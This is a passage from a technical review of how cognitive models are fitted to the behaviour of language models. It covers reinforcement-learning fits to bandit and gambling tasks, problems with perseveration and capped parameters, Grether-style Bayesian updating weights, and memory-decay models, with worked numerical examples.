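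Hayes and colleagues pooled the 30 games for each combination of model, task and prompt, and compared eight versions of the rule. Versions with a relative reward usually fit best, except in one task. The fits also reproduced the confirmation pattern. In the plain record, learning rates averaged 0.48 for outcomes that supported the choice and 0.17 for those that didn't. The rule included a bonus for whichever machine the prompt listed first. This bonus averaged 1.18 in log-odds, so the models would pick the first machine 76% of the time if both machines had equal values. Leaving it out would have added the effect of position to the noise or, worse, to another parameter.

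Choice sharpness fell from an average of 20 in the original pairs to 11 in the new ones. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this could be a kind of forgetting, as it might be in people, but the full record of payouts was still in the prompt. More likely, the rule predicted these choices less well. Hayes and colleagues also found that a rule with no relative reward could reproduce part of the relative-value bias if it had unequal learning rates. Such a rule tends to repeat earlier choices, which were mostly of the better machine in each pair.

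### A "learning rate" that measures memory

The Iowa Gambling Task has four decks of cards. Two pay more on each draw but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a reworded version to five language models and 120 people, with 80 draws per game. All five models chose the good decks more often than the people did. Over the last ten draws, people divided their choices fairly evenly between the two good decks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 88% of its cards from the good deck with rare penalties, while o4-mini took 80% from the one with frequent, smaller penalties.

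Li and colleagues fitted a rule that treats old evidence differently from Rescorla-Wagner. On every draw, the values of all four decks shrink by a factor A, and the chosen deck then gains the utility of its outcome:

new V(a) = A × V(a) + utility, if the player chose deck a
new V(a) = A × V(a), otherwise

The utility is a curved function of the points won or lost, with an extra weight on losses. Li and colleagues call A the learning rate, as is usual for this model, but it is the share of the old value that is kept after each draw. An A of 0.94 therefore means that the influence of past outcomes fades slowly, whereas a learning rate of 0.94 in the Rescorla-Wagner model means that the latest outcome almost completely replaces the old value. The half-life below is the number of draws after which an outcome has lost half its influence.

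| Player | A | Half-life in draws |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 53 |

The models thus used far more of the record than people did. This isn't surprising, because the prompt contained the whole record and the models were instructed to give reasons before choosing. Under the fitted equation, the models also weighted outcomes more evenly than people did, since even weighting would mean an A of 1 and Gemini comes closest to that. Li and colleagues say the opposite, that people "weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly".

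Under Rescorla-Wagner, the value of a deck that always pays 1 unit settles at 1. Under the decay rule with an A of 0.94, the value rises to about 17 if the player keeps choosing that deck. A deck becomes attractive partly because the player has chosen it often, so the rule can describe a habit of sticking with one deck as if it were a long memory for rewards. Some models strongly prefer one of two equally good decks, which could reflect either such a habit or a long memory.

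### A parameter stuck at its limit

Choice sharpness is especially hard to interpret when a model rarely switches options. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 look for gold on two planets, with 200 games of 100 choices per condition. In one condition, both planets yielded gold on a quarter of visits, so neither was the better choice. People in an earlier study divided their choices evenly. The language models nearly always started with planet X and then usually settled on one planet. At a decoding temperature of 0, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its games. After a visit that found nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time.

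A hierarchical Rescorla-Wagner fit gave average learning rates between 0.09 and 0.22. Wang and colleagues capped choice sharpness at 5, and the group averages were between 4.998 and 4.999. A group average that close to the cap had a probability of roughly one in 3,000 under their prior, so the data must have strongly favored high values. They interpret this as "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". On their account, the models learn slowly but choose almost deterministically, so early lucky rewards lead to a fixed preference.

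This is hard to accept. Staying after 97% of losses requires log-odds of ln(0.97/0.03), or 3.48, so with b at 5, the chosen planet's value must exceed the other's by 0.70. Wang and colleagues don't state how they coded rewards for the fit, but they most likely used 1 for gold and 0 for nothing. They count total rewards that way, and if they had used the 100 coins mentioned in the prompt, a b of about 0.16 would have been enough.

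On the 0-to-1 scale, the value of a planet that pays a quarter of the time averages about 0.25. Right after a loss, with a learning rate of 0.15, it averages about 0.21. The other planet's value starts at 0 and can't go lower, so the gap between them is at most about 0.21 on average. Even with b at its upper limit of 5, that gap gives log-odds of 1.06, or a 74% chance of staying. The fitted rule therefore predicts a switch after about a quarter of losses, but DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3%. To match them, b would have to be about 16. Hayes and colleagues, whose rewards also ran from 0 to 1, found an average b of 20.

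The limit also affects the study's evidence on decoding temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 should halve the fitted sharpness, but in this condition the estimates stayed just below 5 at every setting. Wang and colleagues conclude that temperature mainly changes how the behaviour looks, while the underlying strategy persists. But DeepSeek still stayed after about 85% of losses at a temperature of 2, which requires a gap of 0.35. That is still larger than the model can produce, so the estimate would be close to the limit at both temperatures whether or not the true sharpness had changed.

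Li and colleagues hit a similar limit in the Cambridge Gambling Task, where players see ten red and blue boxes and guess which colour hides a coin. One parameter of their model multiplies the log-odds of the colours, and they capped it at 5. The estimates for GPT-4o and o4-mini were 4.98 and 4.99, against 2.9 for people. At 5, an unbiased player would choose red 88% of the time when six boxes are red and four are blue. The language models chose the more common colour almost every time. The estimates show that the true value is high, but the difference between 4.98 and 4.99 is meaningless.

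Raising the limit would let the rule fit better, but it wouldn't explain why the models stay with a choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high sharpness could mean the rule is missing something, and they mention perseveration.

### Repetition that looks like learning

Perseveration means repeating the last choice whatever its outcome was. The simplest way to include it is to add a bonus, k, to the log-odds of the machine the player chose last:

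log-odds of staying = b × (value of last choice − value of the other) + k

The player in the earlier example picked R three times, winning after the first choice and losing after the second. With equal learning rates of 0.5 and no perseveration, the likelihood of those choices was 0.14. Adding a bonus of 2.5 for repeating the previous choice raises it to 0.42, slightly above the 0.38 for learning rates of 0.87 and 0.10 without the bonus. Either explanation can account for the repeated choices, and three choices are too few to decide between them. A rule with no term for repetition can account for staying after a loss only if the loss barely lowered the value, so the estimated learning rate for bad surprises comes out too small.

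Kentaro Katahira first described this problem in fits to human choices. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, then tested it with two kinds of simulated players. The first kind had equal learning rates of 0.5 for good and bad surprises and a tendency to repeat choices, called perseveration. Fitting a rule without perseveration to their choices produced a higher learning rate for good surprises. The second kind had unequal learning rates and no perseveration, but fitting a rule with equal rates and perseveration produced a tendency to repeat. Fitting a hybrid rule with both features recovered the true cause in each case.

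Sugawara and Katahira collected online data from 143 people in each of two versions of the task. The standard fit showed the usual asymmetry. Under the hybrid rule, the asymmetry disappeared if several past choices could influence the next one, but some remained if only the latest choice could. This matters because the 2017 study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues that reported confirmation bias in human learners had allowed for the latest choice only. Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed two older datasets that seemed to show asymmetric learning, and the asymmetry remained in one of them.

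Both processes may well occur in people. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) treats them as important features of human behaviour and examines when each would be useful. Studies of people now sometimes fit all three rules side by side. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* did this to explain why people keep pursuing someone who often rejects them.

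Perseveration could explain other results from Schubert and colleagues besides the basic asymmetry. When Sugawara and Katahira's simulated players saw the outcomes of both machines, repetition alone produced the whole confirmation pattern, including the reversal for the unchosen machine. The experiment with another player doesn't rule out perseveration, because a habit of repeating one's own choices has no obvious way to create an asymmetry in learning from outcomes that followed someone else's. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged that another process might explain their learning rates, but argued that experiments on people had not yet supported the alternatives. Sugawara and Katahira's results weaken that argument.

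Language models may also perseverate. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3 repeated options because recent phrases tend to recur in text, and a bandit prompt is a long list of recent phrases. None of the fits by Schubert, Hayes, Li and Wang and their colleagues includes a perseveration term, so they cannot show how much of the asymmetry would remain if one were added.

The closest thing to a test is *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), a later study by the group behind the planets experiment. Three newer models played games of 250 choices in which the better option changed from time to time without warning. The fit used rewards of +1 and −1 and separate learning rates for gains and losses, and it no longer kept choice sharpness below 5. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched after 4% of losses, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2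 after 21 to 24%, and people after about half.

They fitted the rule twice. In the second fit, a win on one option also lowered the value of the other, and a loss raised it, which makes sense in a game where one option is usually good when the other is bad. These are the estimates for games in which the changes followed a fixed cycle:

| Model | Version of the rule | Gain rate | Loss rate | Sharpness |
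|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Chosen option only | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Both options | 0.47 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Chosen option only | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Both options | 0.37 | 0.14 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Chosen option only | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Both options | 0.26 | 0.08 | 3.3 |

Both rows are fitted to the same Gemini choices, but the learning rates for gains and losses are equal under one version of the rule, while under the other the rate for gains is more than twice the rate for losses. Sharpness fell for all three models. Wang and colleagues now warn that sharpness reflects any consistency in choices that the rule's learning doesn't explain, which could come from a habit of repeating choices regardless of their value. This is more cautious than their interpretation in the planets study. DeepSeek's learning rate for losses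 is tiny under both versions, but a strong habit of repeating choices would also produce a tiny rate.

Choices can help to separate the two explanations, because perseveration does not depend on the outcome. In the planets game, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a single learning rate, a win leaves the chosen planet's value exactly α higher than a loss would have. The log-odds of staying are therefore α × b higher after a win than after a loss, and the bonus k cancels out. Suppose a model switches after 1% of wins and 3% of losses. The difference in log-odds is 1.12, so a learning rate of 0.15 would imply a sharpness of about 7.5. After a typical loss, the log-odds of staying are 3.48, of which value would account for about 1.6 and repetition for the other 1.9. Separate learning rates for wins and losses make the two explanations harder to separate, because a small learning rate for losses can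 again produce some of the same effect as k. The fit must then rely on how the effects of outcomes and choices fade over several rounds. The data from Hayes and colleagues and from the planets study are both published, so anyone could fit the hybrid rule to them.

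## Fitting distorted Bayesian observers to probability judgments

Choices show a belief only indirectly, so the fits to slot-machine games had to estimate a model's learning and its choice sharpness together. When a model states a probability, the researcher can compare it directly with the answer from Bayes' rule. The distorted Bayesian observer describes the difference between the two with its prior weight and evidence weight. Economists call it Grether's model, after David Grether, who tested people with balls drawn from bingo cages.

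### Two weights

In Grether's model,

posterior log-odds = w_P × prior log-odds + w_E × log likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the likelihood ratio is 4. The prior log-odds are −1.386 and the log likelihood ratio is 1.386, so the Bayesian answer is 0.5. Changing one weight at a time, with the other left at 1, gives these answers:

| Changed weight | Usual name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
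| w_P = 0.5 | Base-rate neglect | 0.667 |
| w_P = 1.5 | Over-weighting of the prior | 0.333 |
| w_E = 0.5 | Under-inference | 0.333 |
| w_E = 1.5 | Over-inference | 0.667 |

Each answer appears twice, which causes much of the trouble with such fits.

The weights are a safer guide than labels such as "conservatism", which has more than one meaning. The term often refers to any belief that moves less than Bayes' rule requires, which in this model means an evidence weight below 1. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a prior weight that exceeds the evidence weight, and calls the reverse "representativeness". A model with a prior weight of 0.5 and an evidence weight of 0.8 is therefore conservative by the common definition but shows representativeness by the paper's definition.

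### Distortions of the finished answer

A model might also update correctly and then distort the result when it reports it. A linear-in-log-odds distortion multiplies the Bayesian log-odds by a slope, s, and adds a constant, c:

reported log-odds = s × Bayesian log-odds + c

When c is 0, a belief of 0.9 is reported as 0.75 if s is 0.5 and as 0.988 if s is 2. This distortion gives Grether's model with both weights equal to s, plus a constant. So if the fitted weights are equal and below 1, we can't tell whether the language model updated too little or reported its belief too cautiously.

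An affine distortion averages probabilities instead of log-odds. Cheng, Shen and colleagues describe it in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*:

answer = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian answer

If the reference belief is the prior, a χ of 0.5 moves the answer halfway from the prior to the Bayesian answer. In a variant called motivated updating, the observer sets χ by trading off accuracy against staying close to the prior.

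The affine distortion and a low evidence weight can look the same when the evidence is weak. The table uses the earlier urns, with a prior of 0.5 and a sample of only red balls.

| Red balls drawn | Bayes' rule | w_E = 0.5 | Affine, χ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.604 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.845 | 0.734 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.986 | 0.750 |

After one ball, the distorted answers differ by less than half a percentage point. After ten balls, the observer with half the evidence weight is nearly certain, but the affine observer cannot go above 0.75.

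### The regression and its design

To estimate the weights, the researcher converts each stated probability to log-odds and regresses it on the prior log-odds and the log likelihood ratio. The two slopes are w_P and w_E. The regression usually includes an intercept, which captures any constant preference for one hypothesis, such as the urn that the prompt names first. The scatter around the fitted values measures how noisy the answers are.

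The prior and the evidence have to vary independently. If the prior is the same on every trial, its effect is absorbed into the intercept. If strong evidence always comes with a low prior, the regression can't separate their effects. One workable design crosses priors of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 with likelihood ratios of 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4. All 25 Bayesian answers lie between 0.06 and 0.94. The trials with a ratio of 1 are useful because the evidence is uninformative and the answer should equal the prior.

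Answers of exactly 0 or 1 need special treatment too. Mu and colleagues, whose human data contained a few such answers, assumed that people round to 0 or 1 once their belief passes a threshold, and estimated the thresholds from the most extreme of the other answers. Their conclusions stayed the same when they dropped the answers of 0 and 1, or replaced them with 0.00001 and 0.99999. This check is worth running, but it can't make a dataset usable if most of its answers are extreme.

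Mu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o two experiments that economists had run on people. In one, the model saw up to four draws from one of two cups, could reason in writing, and then stated the probability that the draws came from cup A. In the table, efficiency is the chance of picking the right cup based on the stated probability, as a percentage of a perfect Bayesian's chance. The last row shows the share of the variation in stated probabilities that the Bayesian answer explains.

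| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Variation explained | 0.7% | 41.8% | 88.0% | 63.5% |

GPT-4 did nearly as well as people on efficiency but much worse on the other measure, because a badly wrong probability can still be on the right side of 0.5. GPT-4o weighted the prior and the evidence almost equally, and its sessions differed mainly in noise. About 45% of them had almost none. The noisier sessions had twice the average decoding temperature of the others, so part of the noise came from the temperature the experimenters set.

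The models' written reasoning helped to explain the fits. GPT-3.5 often left out the prior, whereas GPT-4 usually tried to use Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra. Such mistakes can make an answer too high or too low, so a constant bias towards the prior or the evidence would describe them poorly.

In the other experiment, the models saw six balls and only chose a cage, which provides much less information about the weights. A player who always picks the likelier cage makes the same choices with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 0.1 and 0.1, because multiplying the log-odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign. Noise in the choices helps distinguish such weights in principle, but not by much. Mu and colleagues show that weights of 0.8 with a noise setting of 0.2 predict almost the same choices as weights of 0.008 with a noise setting of 0.002. In practice, the ratio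 of the weights can be estimated from choices, but their size can't.

Even the ratio of the two weights varied between tasks. GPT-4 appeared to give the prior more weight than the evidence when it made choices, but less when it stated probabilities. For GPT-3.5, the weights fitted to the six-ball task predicted a seven-ball version badly. GPT-3.5's probability of choosing a cage did not always rise as the evidence for that cage grew stronger, which no pair of positive weights can reproduce.

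### Several explanations for one answer

Suppose a model with a prior of 0.2 is given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and answers 0.667 instead of 0.5. It may have given the prior half its proper weight, or the evidence one and a half times its proper weight. Or it may have applied Bayes' rule exactly but used a likelihood ratio of 8 rather than the researcher's 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives 2 to 1, which is also 0.667.

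Other combinations of prior and evidence distinguish the first two explanations. In the last row, the model receives two independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 4.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | w_P = 0.5 | w_E = 1.5 | Exact Bayes, each ratio of 4 taken as 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
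| 0.8 | 4 | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

At a prior of 0.5, the prior weight has no effect, so an answer above 0.8 must come from how the observer treats the evidence. At a prior of 0.8, neglecting the prior lowers the answer and over-weighting the evidence raises it. But the last two columns are the same in every row, because the logarithm of 8 is 1.5 times the logarithm of 4. More generally, an observer with any evidence weight w_E gives the same answers as an exact Bayesian who takes each likelihood ratio to be the true one raised to the power w_E. Varying the prior and the evidence can't distinguish these two observers, so the researcher has to find out what likelihoods the model assigns.

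*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) varied only the prior, by supplying earlier risk estimates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% for the same patient in otherwise identical prompts. It measured how much the model's next estimate rose for each extra 10 percentage points of supplied risk. This slope isn't a prior weight, because it also depends on how strong the patient's evidence is. If the evidence were uninformative, a Bayesian's estimate would rise by 10 points for each 10-point increase in the prior. If the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 20, raising the prior from 10% to 90% would raise the Bayesian's estimate only from 69% to 99%, or about 4 points per 10-point increase. In log-odds, the same comparison would give a prior weight of 1 in both cases.

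The model may also have a different prior from the one in the prompt. If it starts at 1/3 instead of 0.2, a likelihood ratio of 4 again leads to 0.667. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong priors accounted for most of the deviations in its experiments with biased coins. The models often started with the wrong prior but then updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also had more effect than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. A regression that uses the stated bias as the prior would show base-rate neglect.

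Subjective likelihoods matter most when evidence arrives second-hand. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), someone reports the colour of a chip drawn from one of two urns. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to judge the reporter's reliability, q. If the likelier colour makes up a share p of each urn, the log likelihood ratio of a report is

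ln [((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))]

With p at 0.7, a report should shift the log odds by 0.847 if the reporter is always right, 0.490 if the reporter's accuracy q is 0.8, 0.241 if q is 0.65, and 0 if q is 0.5. If a model assumes q is 0.65 and updates perfectly on that assumption, a researcher who calculates with 0.8 will estimate an evidence weight of about 0.5, even though the model has only misjudged the reporter's accuracy.

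Asking for more than one number can also help. In *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026), people guessed the percentage of red balls in an urn and reported a whole distribution of possible percentages. The distribution has two parameters, which are roughly counts of imagined red and blue balls. If the new sample contains only red balls, the evidence raises only the red count, so any change in the blue count must come from how the person treated the prior. A single update can then reveal the weights on both the prior and the evidence, which it could not do if the person reported only one probability.

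Gonzalez-Fernandez first fitted the two weights alone and found over-inference and base-rate neglect in the group as a whole. Once the model included other biases, such as reading too much into a streak, the evidence for over-inference disappeared but base-rate neglect remained. A fitted weight can therefore reflect effects that the model leaves out. Even noise in the reports can look like base-rate neglect.

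### Getting the likelihoods from the model

Asking a model for its likelihoods in words can lead to infinite ratios, as Vitali and Banaji found. Imran and colleagues avoided this by reading token probabilities. Their prompts pair a conversation with a sentence of evidence and a set of possible conclusions. In one, the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers" and the conclusions are favourite authors, such as Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. For each pair of conclusions, they calculated

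expected update = ln [P(evidence | conclusion 1) / P(evidence | conclusion 2)]

observed update = posterior log-odds − prior log-odds

where the odds compare conclusion 1 with conclusion 2. Every probability is the one the language model gives to the text. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 such comparisons from ten categories. These are some of the results:

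| Model | Parameters | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient itself correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The largest model had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none had any training beyond predicting text, so the trend may not hold for the much larger assistants people use now.

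A correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model whose every update was a tenth of the expected one would still have a coefficient of 1. The slope of the regression of observed on expected updates does measure size. It estimates w_E under the assumption that w_P is 1, because the observed update subtracts the whole prior. By this measure, even the best models updated less than half as much as their own likelihoods implied. Imran and colleagues don't know why. The slope was lower for evidence sentences to which the model assigned a low probability. One possible reason is that the probability of a sentence depends on its exact wording as well as its meaning. This adds noise to the expected updates, and noise in the predictor flattens a regression line.

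Imran and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier version, which scored models by the squared difference between expected and observed updates and found larger models less coherent. They later noticed that a model that gives every token the same probability would get a perfect score, because both updates would always be zero. The squared difference favors small updates, while the correlation doesn't show when updates are too small. Reporting the correlation and the slope together avoids both problems.

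Asking questions separately can also produce inconsistent beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether each set of answers broke a rule of probability, for example by giving exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. When each question had its own chat, most sets broke a rule, and this held for nearly every combination of model and rule type. When all the questions were in one chat, only 10% of sets from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 from Gemma-4-31B broke a rule. A prior, a likelihood and a posterior from three separate calls may therefore be inconsistent even if the model would combine them correctly within a single call.

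A model's own likelihood is not always worth following either. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, published by Apple, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a model to update. Some methods came close to exact Bayesian updates from the model's own probabilities, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world badly.

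In the running example, suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8, but the model gives 4 when asked. An exact update from its stated numbers gives 0.5. If the model skips that calculation and answers 0.667, it is right, but the regression will indicate over-inference. The model may also represent the better ratio in some form and only report it badly. The results from Chen and colleagues are also consistent with this, since an elicited likelihood is just another answer to a question.

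### How much a model's own prior counts

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the prior weight without supplying any prior. They first recorded how probable a model found each possible answer to a problem, and then showed it a message proposing one of them. For example, the problem might be 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator might report 137. Their equation for the odds between the proposed answer and another is

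final log-odds = (1 + a) × initial log-odds + effect of the message

The factor 1 + a is the same quantity as the prior weight. Across more than ten million trials with twelve models, this weight was below 1 wherever it was measured. In the arithmetic problems, where the core test used nine of the models, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.65.

A weight in that range can change which answer a model favours. Suppose a model initially finds 127 twenty times as probable as 137, and the calculator's report has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of 137. By Bayes' rule, the model should still favour 127 by two to one. With a prior weight of 0.4, it favours 137 by about three to one.

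If the model applies the equation again to each new message, the weight on its original belief shrinks to 0.16 after two messages and 0.064 after three. A second message that supports the same answer adds less than the first, because the update also discounts the first message's contribution. Kawada and Kellis observed this diminishing effect, along with effects of message order.

However, the correct prior weight isn't necessarily 1. How much a report of 137 should count depends on how easily the source could have reported 137 by mistake. If the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, then the wrong answers to which the model gives the most probability are also the source's most likely errors, and reports of them should count for less. An exact Bayesian who allowed for this would show a fitted prior weight below 1. One result from Kawada and Kellis counts against this explanation.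 A person's mistakes are probably more like the model's than a calculator's are, so the weight should be lower when the value comes from a user than when it comes from a tool, but it was higher.

The models also failed to use evidence they could produce themselves. In logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases when solving the problem. A fit to their final answers would show strong trust in the message but would not capture the successful check.

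### When the reference answer is uncertain

In everyday tasks, the researcher has to estimate the likelihoods, and an error in those estimates looks like a distortion in the model. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how strongly each piece of testimony pointed to guilt in trials from London's Old Bailey criminal court. Other models then received the testimony in three rounds and stated their beliefs. The moderate correlation with Bayes' rule mentioned earlier comes from cases where the pieces of testimony were roughly independent, and it was weaker for small models. Some of the departure from Bayes' rule may be disagreement about the testimony. If GPT-5 rates a witness as less convincing than Gemini does, GPT-5's evidence weight will look too low.

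Cheng and colleagues also put the equations into the prompt, with chosen values for the weights, and asked models to use them to update their beliefs. Large models could do this approximately, but small ones couldn't. Training small models to follow the equations reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5% for parameter values not seen in training. Researchers can use instructed models to test the fitting method, because fitting a model that reliably follows an instructed weight of 0.5 should return a weight close to 0.5.

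Poker gives a firmer reference, at least for the cards. For *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (2026), Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's hand from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. They compared these beliefs with a probability based on the cards alone and with a Bayesian probability that also used the opponent's actions. Llama gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the reference was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the Bayesian updates was about 0.06.

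Looking only at the evidence weight in these results would be misleading. The slope of a regression line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. If the observed updates are also three to six times as spread out as the Bayesian ones, the slope is only about 0.2 to 0.4. The fit would then show under-inference for a model that greatly overreacts, because its overreactions are almost unrelated to the evidence. The slopes of 0.35 to 0.48 in the table from Imran and colleagues are only slightly higher, but the correlations there were 0.48 to 0.74, so the slope describes a real tendency.

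Reports that share a source cause a different problem. Three copies of one report are worth a single report, while three independent reports are worth three. Many cases lie in between, and Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test for them. Two sources each send three reports about a hidden state, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states how the reports arise, so an exact answer exists. When all three reports from a source agree, their correct weight depends on the correlation between the reports' errors:

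| Correlation within a source | Worth in independent reports | Apparent w_E of an exact Bayesian if the researcher assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

If the researcher ignores the shared source, a model that updates perfectly will therefore appear to under-infer. If the researcher accounts for it, a model that treats the copies as separate evidence will appear to have an evidence weight of up to 3.

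A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on four models with 2,976 sets of reports. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. The rule itself has an error of 0.044, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of these cases, yet its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Whether a correction helps therefore depends on how the model updates without it.

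### What near-exact updating leaves to explain

Filbry and colleagues tested how far reasoning and tools remove these errors. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret the results. Without extended reasoning, none of the five open-weight models updated accurately. By the end, the models gave the true class a probability at least 30 points lower than a Bayesian observer that chose its own experiments did. The newer models often identified the likeliest protein but were too confident or not confident enough, an error that a linear-in-log-odds slope describes. The weaker models did no better than guessing.

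With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but without a tool it made up simulation results or used crude approximations. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian reference.

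Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, where they had to supply their own likelihoods. Reasoning made their beliefs much more consistent, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) describes a similar gain in a task where the player also decides what evidence to collect. In a four-parameter fit, reasoning made models more human-like in how they accumulated evidence and turned beliefs into choices, but it improved their choice of evidence only modestly.

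For a reasoning model with all the numbers in the prompt, a regression will usually return two weights near 1. Occasional arithmetic errors don't create a consistent bias, so the weights provide little information. They remain useful for models that must answer immediately, which many applications require to save time or money, and for models trained only to predict text.

If a model applies Bayes' rule exactly, a researcher can calculate the likelihood ratio it used from its answer, even when the prompt gives no likelihoods. An answer of 0.667 from a prior of 0.2 implies a ratio of 8. A researcher could use this method to measure how much weight a model gives to a witness, a rumour or a critic. Accuracy on urn problems doesn't guarantee accuracy on everyday evidence, but the researcher can check by varying the prior. A model that uses a ratio of 8 should answer 0.889 from a prior of 0.5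 and 0.970 from a prior of 0.8. If the implied ratio changes with the prior, the model is either not updating exactly or not starting from the prior in the prompt.

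## Fitting models of memory across a sequence of evidence

The distorted Bayesian observer gives every piece of evidence the same weight, so it averages over any difference in influence between early and late evidence. Memory models capture that difference with the memory-decay parameter, λ. "Memory" here refers only to the weights in the fitted equation, since the language model can usually still read the whole record.

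### Recency, primacy and leaky accumulation

Recency means giving more weight to late evidence, and primacy means giving more weight to early evidence. The usual model of recency is the leaky accumulator, whose running total of log-odds loses a fixed share before each new piece of evidence arrives:

new total = e^(−λ) × old total + log likelihood ratio

When the memory decay λ is 0.3, the total loses about a quarter of its value at each step. After t draws, draw u has weight e^(−λ(t − u)). Guiomar and colleagues extend this to primacy by letting λ be negative. Draw u then has weight e^(λ(u − 1)), so the first draw counts in full and each later draw counts less than the one before.

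In the urn example, each red ball adds 0.847 to the log-odds and each blue ball subtracts it. With λ at +0.3, the four draws have weights of 0.41, 0.55, 0.74 and 1. For red, red, blue, red, the total is 0.847 × (0.41 + 0.55 − 0.74 + 1), or 1.03, which is a belief of 0.737. With λ at −0.3, the same weights apply in reverse order and the belief is 0.795. Moving the blue ball changes both answers but not the Bayesian one:

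| Order of draws | Bayesian observer | λ = +0.3 | λ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, red, red, red | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.643 |
| red, red, blue, red | 0.845 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| red, red, red, blue | 0.845 | 0.643 | 0.831 |

The middle row alone can't show that memory is involved. An observer that weights all draws equally but has an evidence weight of 0.61 would also answer 0.737. It would give that answer in every order, though, so the other two rows rule it out.

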